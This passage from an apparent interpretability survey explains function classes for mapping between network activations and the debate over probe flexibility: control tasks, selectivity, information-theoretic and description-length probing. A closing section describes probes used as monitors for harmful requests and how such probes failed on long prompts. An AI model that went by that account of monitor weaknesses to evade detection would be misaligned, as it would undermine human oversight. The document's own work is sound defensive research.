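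A poor orthogonal fit shows only that the two spaces differ in geometry. Stretching along one direction is enough to cause a poor fit, even if a linear map could recover everything. It therefore helps to fit an unrestricted linear map as well, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does for face recognition systems. If the linear map fits much better on held-out data, the two spaces share information but not distances.

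### Low-rank maps

A map of rank at most $r$ passes its input through a bottleneck of $r$ numbers:

$$T(h) = UV^\top h, \qquad U, V \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}.$$

The map's output is a linear combination of the columns of $U$, and it depends only on the components of $h$ along the columns of $V$. Adding to $h$ any vector perpendicular to the columns of $V$ therefore leaves the output unchanged. Neuroscientists use low-rank maps to study how activity in one brain region predicts activity in another, and they call the directions that don't affect the output "private dimensions" (Wu and Pillow, 2025, *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*).

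The shortcut mentioned earlier, truncating the unrestricted least-squares matrix $A_{LS}$ to rank $r$, does not in general give the best such map. To see why, let $C = \frac1n \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$ describe how the inputs vary. For any matrix $A$,

$$\frac1n\sum_i \lVert y_i - Ah_i\rVert^2 = \frac1n\sum_i \lVert y_i - A_{LS}h_i\rVert^2 + \big\lVert (A_{LS} - A)\,C^{1/2}\big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The cross term vanishes because the least-squares remainder has no correlation with any input coordinate. Choosing $A$ therefore affects only the last term. Truncating $A_{LS}$ minimises $\lVert A_{LS} - A\rVert_F^2$, which lacks the factor $C^{1/2}$.

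The correct method is *reduced-rank regression*. After finding $A_{LS}$, the researcher computes the fitted values $\hat y_i = A_{LS}h_i$ and finds the $r$ perpendicular directions along which these are largest in mean square. These are the leading eigenvectors of $A_{LS}\,C A_{LS}^\top$. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $E_r$, the best map is

$$A_r = E_r E_r^\top A_{LS}.$$

One method truncates the fitted values rather than the matrix. Another whitens the inputs, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, then truncates the matrix in the rescaled coordinates and undoes the whitening. This gives $A_r = [A_{LS}C^{1/2}]_r\, C^{-1/2}$, where $[\cdot]_r$ keeps the $r$ largest singular values. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026) prove in *On Reduced Rank Regression* that the two methods give the same map.

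Truncating a fitted matrix can explain much less variance than reduced-rank regression at the same rank, as an example adapted from Wu and Pillow's tutorial shows. Suppose the true map is $\operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$ and the inputs have variance 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The two axes contribute $2^2 \times 1 = 4$ and $1^2 \times 9 = 9$ to the target's variance. Truncating the matrix to rank one keeps the larger weight and leaves 9/13 of the variance, or 69%, unexplained. Rank-one reduced-rank regression keeps the second axis and leaves 31% unexplained. If the input variances were equal, both methods would keep the first axis.

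Yoo fits a separate map around each activation, by default from its 64 nearest neighbours. The standard least-squares matrix from 64 examples has rank at most 64, so the shortcut of truncating it to rank 64, the highest rank in the study, removes nothing. The choice of method matters at the lower ranks, from 4 to 32.

Rounding errors can also add to the remainder. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven tested three algorithms for reduced-rank regression on synthetic data. When the inputs varied in only some directions and the computation used 32-bit numbers on a graphics card, two of the algorithms had errors that were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the third's in some settings. Using 64-bit numbers almost always removed the difference. When there are at least as many examples as dimensions, they recommend the algorithm that projects the least-squares fit. This algorithm can also process the data in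 batches.

The best-fitting rank depends on the amount of data and the fitting method, as well as on the number of directions through which one layer influences another. Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of 37 neurons in one visual area of a monkey's brain from that of 111 neurons in another. With ordinary reduced-rank regression, held-out accuracy peaked at rank 4 because noise hid the extra directions, but with a ridge penalty it kept rising until rank 7.

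Low-rank maps assume that only a few directions of the input matter for the target. A good fit may mean that this is true, or only that the inputs themselves vary in few directions, in which case even the identity map looks low-rank. If 64 directions hold 99% of the activations' variance, a rank-64 map predicts an exact copy of the input with 1% error. A low-rank map can also fit badly when the target is an exact copy, which is about the simplest thing a layer could produce. If the inputs vary equally in all 4,096 directions, a rank-64 map leaves 98.4% of the copy unexplained.

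### Diagonal plus low-rank maps

Transformers copy most of their input through the skip connection, so it is natural to allow for the copy separately:

$$T(h) = Dh + UV^\top h,$$

where $D$ is diagonal. In Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal Plus Low-Rank Neural Networks*, the diagonal part is just a multiple of the identity, $\alpha I$. This single extra parameter removes what the paper calls "orthogonal blindness", the inability of a low-rank map to respond to directions it does not read. Attention layers also use low-rank matrices, to compare one token with another. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, add a diagonal to these matrices so that they can express comparisons a low-rank matrix cannot.

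The difficulty of the fit depends on the diagonal part. If $D$ is fixed as the identity, reduced-rank regression on the differences $y_i - h_i$ gives the exact answer. If $D = \alpha I$, the researcher can repeat the regression on $y_i - \alpha h_i$ for different values of $\alpha$ and keep the best fit. If the diagonal is free, there is no general formula, but the researcher can alternate between fitting $D$ and fitting the low-rank part, each time to the residual left by the other. The error never rises, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is not the best.

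The class assumes that the map leaves most directions unchanged or only rescales them, and changes a few in some other way. A good fit supports this description of the whole map, but does not always identify the diagonal and low-rank parts separately. For example, if the map stretches a single coordinate axis, the stretch is both diagonal and rank-1, so the data cannot determine which part it belongs to. A poor fit suggests that the map changes many directions at once. Chen and colleagues measure this by the lowest rank of $W - \gamma I$ over nonzero $\gamma$. A map that makes a quarter turn in each of 2,048 separate planes has the maximum value of 4,096, even though an orthogonal map fits it exactly.

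### Shallow nonlinear maps

**Small networks.** The usual choice is an MLP with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$T(h) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function such as $\max(0, x)$, applied to each unit. There is no formula for the best weights, so researchers fit them by gradient descent, and different starting points can give different maps.

When $m$ is smaller than $d$, the hidden layer is a bottleneck like that of a low-rank map. The network cannot respond to input directions in the null space of $W_1$, and its outputs lie in an affine subspace of at most $m$ dimensions. Chen and colleagues call this second limit "affine collapse". Because of it, when the target is an exact copy of the input and the input varies equally in all 4,096 directions, an MLP with 256 hidden units leaves at least 94% of the variance unexplained. A small MLP doing worse than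 a linear map is therefore not evidence that the target is linear. Fitting the MLP to the residual of a linear map avoids this problem, since the combined class contains every linear map.

The bottleneck does little to prevent memorisation. Chen and colleagues prove that, with common choices of $\phi$, a network with $n$ hidden units can reproduce any $n$ numerical labels for $n$ different inputs, even if its two weight matrices both have rank 1.

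**Kernel methods.** A kernel $k(h, h')$ measures the similarity of two activations. The map is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

$$T(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k(h_i, h)\,\beta_i, \qquad (K + \lambda I)\,\beta = Y .$$

Here $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples, the $\beta_i$ are the rows of $\beta$, and the targets are the rows of $Y$. The equation on the right can be solved exactly, without gradient descent. A common kernel is the Gaussian, $k(h, h') = \exp(-\lVert h - h'\rVert^2 / 2s^2)$. It depends only on distances, so rotating the activations does not change it. Using it means assuming that nearby activations have similar targets, and the width $s$ sets what counts as nearby. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the map reproduces every training target exactly. The restriction therefore comes from $\lambda$ and $s$, which researchers usually set by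 testing on held-out data.

**Low-degree polynomials.** A polynomial of degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates to the linear terms. This class solved the earlier problem of predicting the product of two signs. If the researcher treats every product as another input, ordinary least squares finds the coefficients. The difficulty is the number of coefficients, which is $\binom{d+\ell}{\ell}$ per output for degree $\ell$. At $d = 4{,}096$, a quadratic probe with one output has about 8.4 million.

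One could keep only a few of the products, but that restriction depends on the coordinates. Rotating two axes by 45 degrees turns $x_1x_2$ into $(z_1^2 - z_2^2)/2$, and a general rotation of all 4,096 can turn it into more than eight million terms. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, limit the number of products of weighted sums instead:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{R} (v_k^\top h + b_k)(w_k^\top h + c_k) + g(h),$$

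where $g$ is affine. A change of coordinates alters the vectors $v_k$ and $w_k$ but not the number of products, $R$. With $R = 1$ the probe has about 12,000 parameters. On a task that required comparing information from different tokens, Lee and Kondor found that adding one such product to a linear probe raised its AUROC by 17 to 20 percentage points in models from the Pythia family. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) They also derive the polynomial classes from an argument about symmetry.

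If a nonlinear map beats a linear one on held-out data, the target depends on the activations in some way that the linear map could not express. This comparison is useful for finding out whether a relation exists, but less useful for deciding whether two representations are alike. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that a deep MLP can "manufacture" the structure of one network from the activations of an unrelated one. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) similarly kept its map between two language models linear because a nonlinear map could bend each region of the space separately. In either case, we can conclude little from a nonlinear map's failure, because the network used as the map may have been too narrow or gradient descent may have found a poor solution.

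### Parameter counts and changes of coordinates

The next table gives the number of free parameters when inputs and outputs both have $d$ coordinates. For low-rank maps the number is $r(2d - r)$, slightly less than the $2dr$ entries in $U$ and $V$, because different pairs of $U$ and $V$ can give the same map. The last column lists changes of coordinates that leave the relative squared error of the best map unchanged.

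| Class | Free parameters | At $d = 4{,}096$ | Changes that do not affect the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | $d$ | 4,096 | Rescaling input coordinates; reordering both spaces in the same way |
| Orthogonal | $d(d-1)/2$ | 8,386,560 | Rotating either space |
| Orthogonal with scale | $d(d-1)/2 + 1$ | 8,386,561 | Rotating either space; scaling either by one common factor |
| Rank 64 | $r(2d-r)$ | 520,192 | Any invertible linear map of the inputs; rotating the targets |
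| Diagonal plus rank 64 | $d + r(2d-r)$ | 524,288 | Same as diagonal |
| MLP, 64 hidden units | $2dm + m + d$ | 528,448 | Same as rank 64 |
| Quadratic polynomial | $d(d+1)(d+2)/2$ | about 34 billion | Same as rank 64 |
| Any linear map | $d^2$ | 16,777,216 | Same as rank 64 |

A Gaussian kernel map does not fit the table because its size grows with the number of training examples. With 16,000 examples, it has about 66 million coefficients.

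The guarantees in the last column hold when the researcher finds the best map in the class. A ridge penalty breaks some of them, because stretching an input direction changes how large its weight has to be. If the diagonal part of a diagonal plus low-rank map is restricted to $\alpha I$, applying the same rotation to both spaces also leaves the error unchanged.

### The classes on known targets

With real activations, it is hard to tell whether the remaining error comes from the network, the inputs or the function class. Calculating the error for known linear targets separates these sources. Let the target be exactly $y = Ah$, and let the inputs be isotropic, with equal variance in all directions. The relative squared error of a linear map $T$ is then $\lVert A - T\rVert_F^2 / \lVert A\rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert A\rVert_F^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ and $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of $A$.

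With the best diagonal map, the numerator is the sum of the squares of the off-diagonal entries of $A$. With the best orthogonal map, it is $\sum_j (\sigma_j - 1)^2$, where $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of $A$, or $\sum_j \sigma_j^2 - (\sum_j \sigma_j)^2/d$ if the map can also include a scale factor. With the best rank-1 map, it is the sum of the squares of all singular values except the largest.

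| Class | 90° rotation, $d=2$ | $\operatorname{diag}(3,1)$, $d=2$ | $I + 5uu^\top$, $d=100$, $u$ spread evenly | $I + 5uu^\top$, $d=100$, $u$ on an axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 100% | 0% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Orthogonal | 0% | 40% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Orthogonal with scale | 0% | 20% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Rank 1 | 50% | 10% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Diagonal plus rank 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rotation sends each axis to the other, so its matrix has only zeros on the diagonal and the best diagonal map is zero. Both singular values are 1, and a rank-1 map captures one of them. For $\operatorname{diag}(3,1)$, the squared singular values sum to $9 + 1 = 10$. The best orthogonal map is the identity, which has an error of 2 on the first axis and so leaves a squared error of $4/10$ of the total. If the map can also be scaled, the best scale is 2, which gives an error of 1 on each axis and reduces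 the fraction to $2/10$.

In the last two columns, $u$ is a unit vector, and the target copies its input but makes the component along $u$ six times as large. The target has one singular value of 6 and 99 equal to 1, so their squares sum to $36 + 99 = 135$. The best rank-1 map fits only the stretched direction and leaves $99/135$ of this total. The best orthogonal map copies the input without stretching it and leaves $25/135$. If every coordinate of $u$ is 0.1, each diagonal entry of the target matrix is 1.05, and the best diagonal map misses the off-diagonal entries, which account for $24.75/135$. If $u$ lies on an axis, the off-diagonal entries are all zero and a diagonal map fits the target exactly.

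These classes do not form a ladder from simple to complex. The diagonal class is the worst in the first column and exact in the second, while the orthogonal class does the reverse. Rank 1 beats both orthogonal classes in the second column and loses badly to them in the third. Some classes do contain others. Adding a scale or a low-rank part can never make the best fit worse, and rank 2 includes rank 1. But diagonal and orthogonal maps overlap only in maps that flip the signs of some coordinates, and no map of rank below $d$ is orthogonal. When one of these classes fits better than another, the comparison shows what kind of map the target resembles, not how complicated it is. (Diagonal plus rank 1 gives zero in the first two columns for a dull reason. In two dimensions that class contains every linear map.)

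The last two columns describe the same stretch in different coordinates. Rotating both spaces turns one into the other and changes only the diagonal error, from 18.3% to zero. A transformer's residual stream has no preferred axes in principle, so a diagonal remainder may reflect the choice of coordinates as much as the network. Refitting after a random rotation of both spaces tests this and takes little compute. If the diagonal error changes a lot, the original axes mattered.

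The number of parameters in a class predicts very little about which maps it can fit. In 100 dimensions, the class of orthogonal maps with a scale has 4,951 free parameters. Its best approximation to $I + 5uu^\top$ is 1.05 times the identity, which a class with a single parameter also contains. The diagonal plus rank-1 class has 299 parameters and fits the same map exactly. At $d = 4{,}096$, orthogonal maps have about half as many free parameters as the full linear class, yet none can double the length of a vector. Permutations of the 4,096 coordinates have no continuous parameters, but there are more than $10^{13{,}000}$ of them.

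The rankings also depend on the inputs. Suppose that $A$ is still $I + 5uu^\top$ in 100 dimensions, but the input variance is now 100 times as large along $u$ as along any perpendicular direction. The stretched direction then contributes $36 \times 100 = 3{,}600$ to the target's variance, and the other 99 directions still contribute 99. The rank-1 error falls from 73.3% to 2.7%, while the orthogonal error rises from 18.5% to 67.6%. Language model activations are far from isotropic, so a researcher who finds that a low-rank map fits well should check how much of the input variance lies in the directions the map depends on.

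## How flexible a classifier trained on activations should be

Researchers have debated the choice of function class most persistently for probes. A flexible probe can find a property that a linear one misses. But it can also compute the property from other information in the activations, and then its success is weak evidence of what the network had computed.

### The case for linear probes

Alain and Bengio used affine maps followed by a softmax as probes, and gave two reasons for keeping them linear. The last layer of an image classifier is a map of the same form, so the earlier layers have to arrange the activations until linear boundaries can separate the classes. A linear probe on an intermediate layer measures how linearly separable the classes are at that point. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor solution, as it can when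 the probe is an MLP.

The argument from the last layer concerns the classes the network is trained to output, but most probing of language models concerns properties the model never has to output, such as part of speech. A weaker version of the argument carries over to transformers. Each neuron in an MLP layer first takes a weighted sum of the (normalised) activation, so a linear probe tests roughly what one neuron of the next layer could pick up before its nonlinear function. Several neurons together can still use information that no single weighted sum reveals, such as the product of two signs.

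*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reported that MLP probes were by then at least as popular as linear ones. Supporters of MLP probes argued that networks might encode useful properties nonlinearly. They could also point out that both kinds of probe tended to show the same trends.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe scores well because the representation encodes linguistic structure or because the probe has just learned the task. To find out, they gave the same probe a second task that it could solve only by memorising.

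In part-of-speech tagging, the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often. They then relabelled the corpus so that every occurrence of a word carried its random tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" drew the tag for past-tense verbs, it became a past-tense verb everywhere. Finally they trained a fresh probe of the same design on the new labels. The *selectivity* of the probe is

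$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A word keeps its tag in new sentences, so a probe that has memorised the common words will also score well on held-out data. Held-out data would expose this memorisation if every example had its own random label. With fixed tags, the highest expected score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus some correct guesses on the rest.

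The other real task was to find which word each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always choose itself, always choose the first word of the sentence, or always choose the last.

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo's lower layer, using 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of hand-parsed English. The tagging probes were linear maps and MLPs. For dependencies, a bilinear probe replaces the linear one and scores word $j$ as the parent of word $i$ by $h_j^\top A h_i$. The MLPs had one or two hidden layers, by default with 1,000 units each. The bottom three rows of the table show probes whose settings they chose with selectivity in mind. All numbers are percentages or percentage points.

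| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Selectivity | Dependencies: real | Dependencies: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
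| MLP, one hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

With default settings, the MLPs beat the linear probe by only a tenth of a point on real tags but by more than 20 points at memorising random ones, so their small gain on the real task could easily come from memorisation. On dependencies the MLPs have a larger lead of three to five points, but they learn arbitrary rules about as well as they learn grammar.

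Cutting the one-layer MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on real tags by a tenth of a point and its control score by 12 points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also helped at the right strength. So did training the tagging probes on fewer sentences, which suggests that real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some numbers during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. At a rate of 40%, it slightly raised the MLPs' control scores on tags, but it improved the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7.

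Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. The linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from the lower layer and 96.6% from the upper one, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the lower layer and 31.4 on the upper. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the lower layer, which would help with both the real task and the control. The conditional measure described earlier shifted the comparison in the same direction, but only halved the lower layer's lead.

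Selectivity is less reliable for comparing layers or tasks than for choosing a probe. A layer can score as more selective because it makes words harder to recognise, even if it makes grammar no clearer. Scores also aren't comparable across tasks, because remembering which of 45 tags goes with a word is harder than remembering which of three rules does.

Selectivity also assumes that the probe is separate from the network. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan instead trained a short sequence of vectors to put in front of the input and let the frozen language model produce the label. On a control task, such a probe can use the model's full ability to recognise words and store associations, so a high score would count against the probe even if the added vectors had learned almost nothing about grammar. An untrained copy of the model is a better baseline, because any success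 on it must come from training the probe. Li and colleagues concluded that prompting extracted at least as much as ordinary probes while learning much less on its own.

### How much a linear probe can memorise

The linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right. In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition* (1965), Thomas Cover worked out how much such a classifier can memorise. Suppose $n$ points in $d$ dimensions are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. A linear probe without an offset labels a point $h$ by the sign of $w^\top h$. There are $2^n$ ways to assign two labels to the points, and $C(n,d)$ is the number of these that some choice of $w$ reproduces.

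Now add a point. Every labelling that the probe could reproduce before still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels if a boundary that gives the old labels can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. A boundary forced through one point has one dimension fewer in which to vary, so this happens for $C(n,d-1)$ labellings. Therefore

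$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1), \qquad C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Dividing by $2^n$ gives the share of labellings that the probe can reproduce, which equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $n \le d$, there are at most $d-1$ tosses, so the chance is 1 and the probe can reproduce every labelling. When $n = 2d$, there are $2d-1$ tosses, and by symmetry the chance is one half.

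At $d = 4{,}096$, the width of Llama-2-7B, a linear probe can therefore fit any two-way labelling of 4,096 examples and half of all labellings of 8,192. (An offset raises these numbers to 4,097 and 8,194.) The fraction of labellings it can fit drops from about 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400 and less than one in $10^{16}$ at 9,000. Because the probe can fit almost any labelling of 5,000 examples, a perfect fit to a training set of that size is no evidence that the activations encode the labelled property.

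Cover's count concerns the points used for fitting, but it helps explain the control scores because the random tags are assigned to words, and the same words recur in the held-out text. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, and a few thousand common words make up most of English text. A linear probe that memorizes the tags for many of those words will get many held-out tokens right.

Restricting a probe to linear functions does little to limit it when the activations have many dimensions and there are few examples. Further restrictions matter more. Hewitt and Liang's rank limit of 10 lowered the linear probe's score on the control task by seven points and its score on the real task by only 0.2. A penalty on the weights also shrinks the function class, because arbitrary labellings often need large weights to separate nearby points.

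### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole attempt to hold probes back. For them, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between a property $T$, such as a word's tag, and its representation $R$. A probe supplies a distribution $q(t \mid r)$ in place of the unknown true one, $p(t \mid r)$. Its expected loss is

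$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb E_r\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\Vert\, q(\cdot \mid r)\big).$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Suppose that the tags have an entropy of 3 bits, and that a linear probe's loss is 0.5 bits and an MLP's is 0.4. Subtracting each loss from the entropy gives lower bounds of 2.5 and 2.6 bits on the information the representation holds about the tag. Both bounds are correct, but the MLP's is closer to the actual amount, and a better probe would come closer still. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should always use the most accurate probe available, and that learning the task is the same as extracting the information. The probe's only input is the representation, so any information it uses must already be there. On this view, a high score on random tags is not a problem either, because the activations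 do contain word identity.

The inequality holds for expected loss on new data, but a probe that memorises its training examples can have a lower loss on them than the true distribution allows.

Pimentel and colleagues themselves raise a larger difficulty. As explained earlier, mutual information cannot show what a network's layers accomplish. BERT's vectors very likely determine the sentence, so perfect probes would give BERT and the raw text the same score. Pimentel and colleagues therefore doubt whether probing is well grounded, and they call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract, which usable information provides.

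In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose *control functions*, which change the representation and leave the labels alone. A control function $c$ might discard the context and keep only the identity of the word. The *gain* is the information that goes missing:

$$\mathcal G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = I(T;R \mid c(R)).$$

They estimated the gain for BERT in eleven languages. For part of speech, BERT's estimate was higher than the control's in only five languages. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, it was higher in all eleven, but by no more than 12%. They infer that most words are hardly ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes tagging an uninformative test. This supports Hewitt and Liang's caution about high tagging scores on different grounds. The estimates are rough because each one subtracts one lower bound from another. The result is not itself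 a bound, and it can be negative even though the true gain cannot.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's original question by rearranging the same equation:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathbb E_r\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q).$$

A low loss can come from a large $I(T;R)$, which is taken to mean a rich representation, or from a small divergence, which is taken to mean that the probe has learned the task. The divergence can only push the loss above its minimum, so the equation does not show that a better probe exaggerates the information in a representation. The equation matters more for comparing two representations, because one may get a lower loss only because the probe came closer to the minimum loss for that representation.

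Zhu and Rudzicz then compared control tasks with control functions. When cross-entropy is the score, both methods estimate their target with the error

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_c \,\Vert\, q_c),$$

apart from constants, where $c$ marks the control and the divergences are averages over the data. The error is small if the probe fits the control about as well as it fits the real task. Their derivation treats control labels as independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because a word's random tag depends on the word, and the MLPs recovered it more than 92% of the time. The term this adds is the same for every probe on a given representation, so it does not change which probe comes out best.

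The experiments offer much weaker support. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on part of speech in English, French and Spanish, and ranked them by selectivity in accuracy and by gain in cross-entropy. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion were similar, from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are close to zero, and they mostly show that changing from accuracy to cross-entropy reorders the probes almost completely. None of the three pairs of criteria they tested uses cross-entropy for both controls, the case their algebra covers. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect the two criteria to select the same probe, even though the criteria nearly coincide in theory.

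### Charging for complexity

One can also allow a probe of any complexity and count that complexity when scoring it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations. Only the sender has the labels, and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, $n$ labels from $K$ equally likely classes take $n\log_2 K$ bits. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, a probe can shorten the message.

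In *online coding*, sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and split the data at points $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both sides train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

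where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Nobody has to transmit the weights, because the receiver can compute them too. A probe that needs many examples pays for them through bad predictions on the early blocks.

Take 1,600 two-way labels, split at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. On representation A, the probe's average loss over the four later blocks is 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 bits per label. On B it is 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.05. An ordinary test after training would find the two about equal. The code for A takes

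$$100 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 200 \text{ bits},$$

and the code for B takes

$$100 + 90 + 140 + 160 + 40 = 530 \text{ bits}.$$

Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, which charges for the weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathbb E_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(y_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n})\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that both sides fix beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The second term is larger when the probe has to set its weights more precisely. Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree and give more stable and informative results than accuracy does.

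The bits needed for learning make up a smaller share of the total as the dataset grows. If the example continued to 102,400 labels at 0.05 bits each, A would take 5,240 bits and B 5,570. The gap would still be 330 bits, but it would fall from more than half of B's total to 6%. With enough data, the length per label approaches the lowest loss the class can reach, and the method provides little more information than an ordinary probe. Lengths also depend on the probe and on where one splits the data, so they are comparable only when both stay the same.

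*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity to show the whole trade-off. A probe is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other probe is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The area under the frontier summarises the representation. One of the paper's measures of complexity is the nuclear norm of a linear probe's matrix (the sum of its singular values), a smooth substitute for rank. Another is how well the probe can fit randomly reassigned labels.

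Hewitt and Liang's results illustrate this trade-off if control accuracy is used to measure how much a probe can memorise. Across their default, dropout and tuned probes, the frontier for part-of-speech tags starts with the rank-10 linear probe, which has 97.0% accuracy and 64.0% control accuracy. The default linear probe reaches 97.2%, with control accuracy of 71.2%. The most accurate MLP reaches 97.5%, only 0.3 points more than the default linear probe, while its control accuracy is 22 points higher, at 93.4%. Flexibility helps more on dependencies, where the frontier rises from 90.4% accuracy with 73.7% control accuracy to 94.7% with 93.5%. Anyone who reports a single probe chooses one point on the frontier without showing the others.

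Pimentel and colleagues found that, by their own measure, static word vectors seemed to encode more about word forms and syntax than BERT did. They attributed this to the tasks, since tagging words and labelling single relations need little context. When the probe had to produce a full parse of the sentence, BERT did far better than the static vectors.

### Control tasks in recent work

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives advice close to Hewitt and Liang's. It recommends the least expressive probe that works, with control-task baselines and a comparison with random representations. It advises caution when an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails, since the MLP may be computing the property from other features.

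Researchers have had to design new controls for new shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They took the activation at one token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the prompt asked for the answer alone. Linear probes, one for each of 25 tasks, predicted from the inserted activation whether the model would then answer correctly, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B.

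Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a token's position alone. Assigning random labels to words would not reveal this shortcut, so Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls based on position. The first gives every activation at a given position the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other link between activations and labels. Control probes averaged about 0.6 on the random labels and between 0.53 and 0.55 on the shuffled ones, well below the real probes. The real probes beat the shuffled-label controls in all 50 combinations of task and model, though by only 0.04 for one task in Qwen.

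A linear probe can predict a property well without its weights pointing along the direction in which the property changes the activations, because it may weight some coordinates only to cancel noise in others. In these probes, the weight vector had a median cosine similarity of only 0.30 (Llama) and 0.23 (Qwen) with the pattern of activation associated with the probe's output. That pattern almost matched the difference between the average successful and unsuccessful activations.

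### Probes as monitors

A company that monitors its models has less reason to care whether the network or the probe does the computation that identifies a harmful request. A probe that reliably catches requests for help with cyberattacks is useful either way. The monitor has to use little compute and work on inputs unlike its training data, so how flexible the probe should be depends on the errors it makes and the compute it needs.

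In their work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues designed new kinds of probe because existing ones failed on long prompts. The new probes differ from a plain linear probe mainly in how they combine evidence from many tokens, since averaging can hide a short harmful passage. They worked on long prompts, but handling other kinds of new input also required more varied training data. The researchers got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier.

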